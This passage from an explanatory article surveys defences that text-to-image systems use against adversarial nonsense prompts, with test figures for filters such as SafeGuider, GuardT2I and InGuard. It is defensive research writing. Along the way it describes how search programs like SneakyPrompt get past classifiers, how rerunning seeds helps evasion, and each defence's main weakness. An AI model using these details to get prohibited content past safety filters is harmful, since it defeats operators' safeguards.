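The 51% comes from the 200 prompts in a benchmark called I2P that were most likely to produce nudity, so it isn't a false-alarm rate for the general public. The benchmark draws on prompts from online communities, which are often lists of keywords and artists' names instead of sentences. That may be why the detector flagged so many. Still, it treated half of these prompts as gibberish even though nobody had altered them to get past a filter.

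The 100% probably also overstates performance, because the searched prompts were highly incoherent as a whole, whereas "The mowwly is on the cushion" has one strange word in a normal sentence.

False alarms matter a great deal because most prompts are harmless. If one prompt in 1,000 uses nonsense to hide a prohibited request, a detector that always catches it but has a 51% false-alarm rate would also stop about 509 harmless prompts for every hidden request. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would still stop about 50.

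These detectors most affect people whose writing has high perplexity, meaning the language model rates it as unlikely. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that this can include technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon. The detectors do not address newer test prompts written in readable language, and a perplexity threshold of 1,000 missed more than 80% of those in *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025).

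### Checking the prompt word by word

Yang and colleagues also proposed comparing each token's embedding, rather than the whole prompt's, with banned concepts, so that harmless words wouldn't dilute the harmful one. They expected this to block their own search program, but they don't report testing it.

*PurifyGen* (2025) warns that a token's similarity to banned concepts is unreliable on its own, because an embedding can be close to both safe and unsafe concepts, or to neither. It therefore measures the token's distance to both and treats the token as risky if the banned concepts are at least as close as the safe ones. A nonsense word may well be far from both, and then a small difference between two large distances decides the result.

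Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, a safety system from the Chinese company Alibaba, look at what happens when a token is missing. Their program replaces one token, encodes the prompt again, and computes

dᵢ = ‖(I − P) p₋ᵢ‖

Here p₋ᵢ is the average embedding of the prompt without token i, and (I − P) removes the part of it that points towards the banned concepts. If what remains is unusually large, token i probably supplied much of the banned meaning. The token's score is dᵢ divided by the average d of the other tokens.

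For example, suppose birds are banned and a prompt has four tokens, one of which is "bird". The distance is 0.9 when "bird" is left out and 0.5 when any other token is left out. "Bird" then scores 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each of the other tokens scores about 0.8. The program weakens the banned meaning in the high-scoring tokens and lets the generator continue, so the user still gets a picture.

In tests on five image generators, this step turned 30% to 68% of unsafe pictures into safe ones and needlessly changed 1% to 8% of harmless ones. However, the test prompts were mostly descriptions of real pictures, and Wang and colleagues leave robustness against deliberately altered prompts to future work.

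Macaronic words could be especially hard for this method to catch. If a prompt consists only of "uccoisegeljaros" and its pieces contribute about equally, replacing any one piece has about the same effect, so every token scores about 1 and none stands out. Replacing whole words would help when the nonsense word is part of a sentence, but not when it is the entire prompt.

### Training a filter on nonsense

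Another option is to train a classifier on examples of nonsense prompts. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the summary embedding from Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Their training data was about 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 harmful prompts in mostly readable language, and 2,000 harmful prompts containing strings found by search.

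They then tested it on prompts from other sources, including Yang and colleagues' search program SneakyPrompt and P4D, which tunes inserted tokens. The harmless prompts were 2,000 photo captions.

| Filter | SneakyPrompt prompts missed | P4D prompts missed | Harmless captions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 33% | 70% | 1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 19% | 35% | 0.2% |
| Open-source text classifier | 7% | 15% | 35% |
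| GuardT2I | 7% | 11% | 48% |
| SafeGuider | 3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Stable Diffusion's image check | 36% | 29% | 0.6% |

GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into readable text, which seems well suited to nonsense words. It caught most of the altered prompts but also blocked nearly half of the harmless captions. SafeGuider was the only filter in the table that did well on all three measures.

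However, these prompts were not found by searching against SafeGuider, and that can make a large difference. The open-source classifier missed only 7% of the SneakyPrompt prompts here, but when Yang and colleagues' program searched against what appears to be the same classifier, it got past it 79% of the time. They also warned that anyone who trains a filter on known examples should expect attackers to find new ones.

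*AEIOU* (2024) tested its detector, which sits inside Stable Diffusion's text encoder, against a live search in which SneakyPrompt tried to get 100 harmful prompts past it. None produced a prohibited picture, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. That would still be very low. *AEIOU* attributes the result to SneakyPrompt replacing only a few tokens, so most of the prompt's meaning survives. This is encouraging for nonsense words in sentences, but a single nonsense word used as the whole prompt gives the detector no context to use.

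*PromptGuard* (2025) guides the image model with a "soft prompt" rather than relying on a filter. The soft prompt is a set of learned numbers that works like extra text. In its tests, almost none of the pictures generated from SneakyPrompt's invented words were unsafe.

In SafeGuider's training data, all the searched strings were examples of harmful prompts, while the harmless examples were captions in normal English. The network could therefore have learned to classify strange text as harmful regardless of its meaning. Qi and colleagues found that the embeddings of searched strings were very different from those of harmless captions, so the network could have used that difference to tell them apart.

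The filter could still be acting as a gibberish detector, with the same drawbacks. Its low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because Qi and colleagues measured that rate only on photo captions. A better test would include harmless macaronic words, misspellings, and prompts in Finnish or Tagalog. If the filter blocked "uccoisegeljaros" when only violence was banned, it would be reacting to gibberish rather than to banned content.

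Wang and colleagues tested their prompt classifier on some difficult harmless requests. For instance, they banned the cartoon character Doraemon but allowed "a round blue robot animal without ears". Classifiers that used the image generator's own text encoder wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% and 13% for two classifiers built on separate language models. Sharing an encoder with the image generator seems to reduce false alarms, at least for prompts made of real words.

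### Making the text encoder sturdier

The defences so far try to recognize nonsense or its meaning. One could also change the text encoder so that small spelling changes matter less. In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues described this kind of robustness as underexplored. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, worked on it by training CLIP's text encoder further on 80,000 captions. For each caption, their program does the following:

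1. It puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position where this changes the embedding most.
2. It tries 50 random characters at that position and keeps the one that changes the embedding most.
3. It adjusts the encoder to bring the altered caption's embedding closer to the one that the original CLIP gave the unaltered caption.

The quantity that training tries to make small is

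‖f_CLIP(S) − f_θ(S′)‖²

where S is the caption, S′ is the altered caption, f_CLIP is the original encoder and f_θ is the new one. The program rejects changes that create a new English word, since changing "cat" to "car" should change the picture. Because the new encoder imitates the original CLIP's embeddings, it can replace the old one in an image generator without any retraining of the image network.

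One test used CLIP to sort news articles by topic. When an attacker could change the single most damaging character, accuracy was 44.5% with the ordinary text encoder and 63.2% with the new one. On unaltered text, the new encoder was slightly less accurate, at 78.0% compared with 78.7%. With four or more characters changed, the ordinary encoder's accuracy was close to zero, and the new encoder's was higher.

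Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried the new encoders in the image generator SDXL, changing two characters per caption. They printed five examples. Compared with the pictures from the unaltered captions, the original SDXL's pictures were completely different for two of the five. With the new encoders, all five pictures resembled those from the unaltered captions, though some details were wrong. Five captions are very few, but the new encoders also got better automatic scores on a larger set.

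This probably doesn't help much with wholly invented words. The training used single-character changes, and the news test went up to five, but "Oisvogajaro" is at least seven changes away from each of the bird words it comes from, even ignoring accents. A string like "Apoploe vesrreaitais" isn't a misspelling of anything, so the training gives the encoder no particular target for it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not study changes to whole tokens, because these often alter the meaning.

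For misspellings, the benefit depends on where the company uses the new encoder. A filter built on it should be more likely to catch "brid", because the encoder should place it closer to "bird". But if only the image model has the new encoder, it will draw birds more reliably for a misspelling that a word list still misses. The new encoder also helps people who type badly, whereas a dictionary check would block their prompts.

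### Checking the finished picture

An image classifier checks only the generated picture, so if DALL-E 2 draws a bird, the check works the same way whether the user typed "bird" or "uccoisegeljaros". It also isn't triggered by names, typing errors or rare languages in the prompt.

Millière suggested two ways to catch nonsense prompts from the pictures they produce. A company could train a classifier on pictures, or it could find the words whose embeddings are closest to the picture's and check them against an ordinary word list. The second method would turn up the word "bird" for a picture of a bird, even if the user had avoided typing it.

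Stable Diffusion's built-in check, which has a list of 17 banned concepts, missed about a third of the altered prompts in tests by Qi and colleagues. Their figures count everything that passed, including any pictures that contained nothing prohibited, so the true miss rate may be lower. The check covers only sexual content, and it let through between 21% and 94% of prompts about violence and other themes, depending on the collection.

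A user can also get more chances to evade a check by rerunning a prompt with new seeds. If the check misses 10% of prohibited pictures, and the misses are independent, a user who generates five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through.

Wang and colleagues tested a text classifier and an image classifier together on five generators. Without any filter, between 44% and 57% of requests ended safely. With both classifiers, 97% to 99% did, counting blocked requests as safe, but the classifiers also blocked 9% to 11% of harmless requests. The researchers' own system reached about 98% to 99% while blocking or altering only 3% to 5% of harmless requests.

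An ordinary image check also wastes computing time, since the company pays for a picture that it then discards. Wang and colleagues reduce this cost by checking about halfway through. At each step, the network's output already implies an estimate of the final picture:

estimate = current noisy picture + (1 − t) × predicted direction

Here t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished picture, and the predicted direction is the network's estimate of how to get from one to the other. A classifier checks this estimate and can stop the process at that point, which avoids at least half of the steps for a blocked picture. The classifier's combined score for catching prohibited content and avoiding false alarms was at most 1.7 percentage points below that of a check on the finished picture.

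### What each defence inspects

| Defence | What it inspects | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary check | Spelling of each word | Real words in odd places | People who use names, make typing errors or write in languages with small dictionaries |
| Perplexity or gibberish detector | How likely the text is | One strange word in a long prompt | People who write keyword lists, jargon or mixed languages |
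| Word-by-word embedding check | Meaning of each token | Hints spread over several tokens | People whose harmless words are close to a banned concept |
| Filter trained on nonsense | Embedding of the prompt | Strings unlike the training examples | Possibly anyone with unusual spelling, but nobody has tested this |
| Sturdier text encoder | Nothing, but it changes the embedding | Words far from any real spelling | Everyone, through slightly lower accuracy |
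| Image check | The picture | Content outside its categories, and repeated attempts | The company, and people whose harmless pictures it blocks |

Combining defences works best when they fail on different prompts. In tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's text filter missed 33% of the SneakyPrompt prompts and Stable Diffusion's image check missed 36%. If these misses were independent, about 12% of the prompts would get past both. The true share could be anywhere from 0% to 33%, because Qi and colleagues didn't report the overlap. Together, the two checks would block at most about 1.6% of the harmless captions. An image check and a text filter at least have different inputs, whereas a dictionary and a gibberish detector will often flag the same strange words and miss the same readable prompts.
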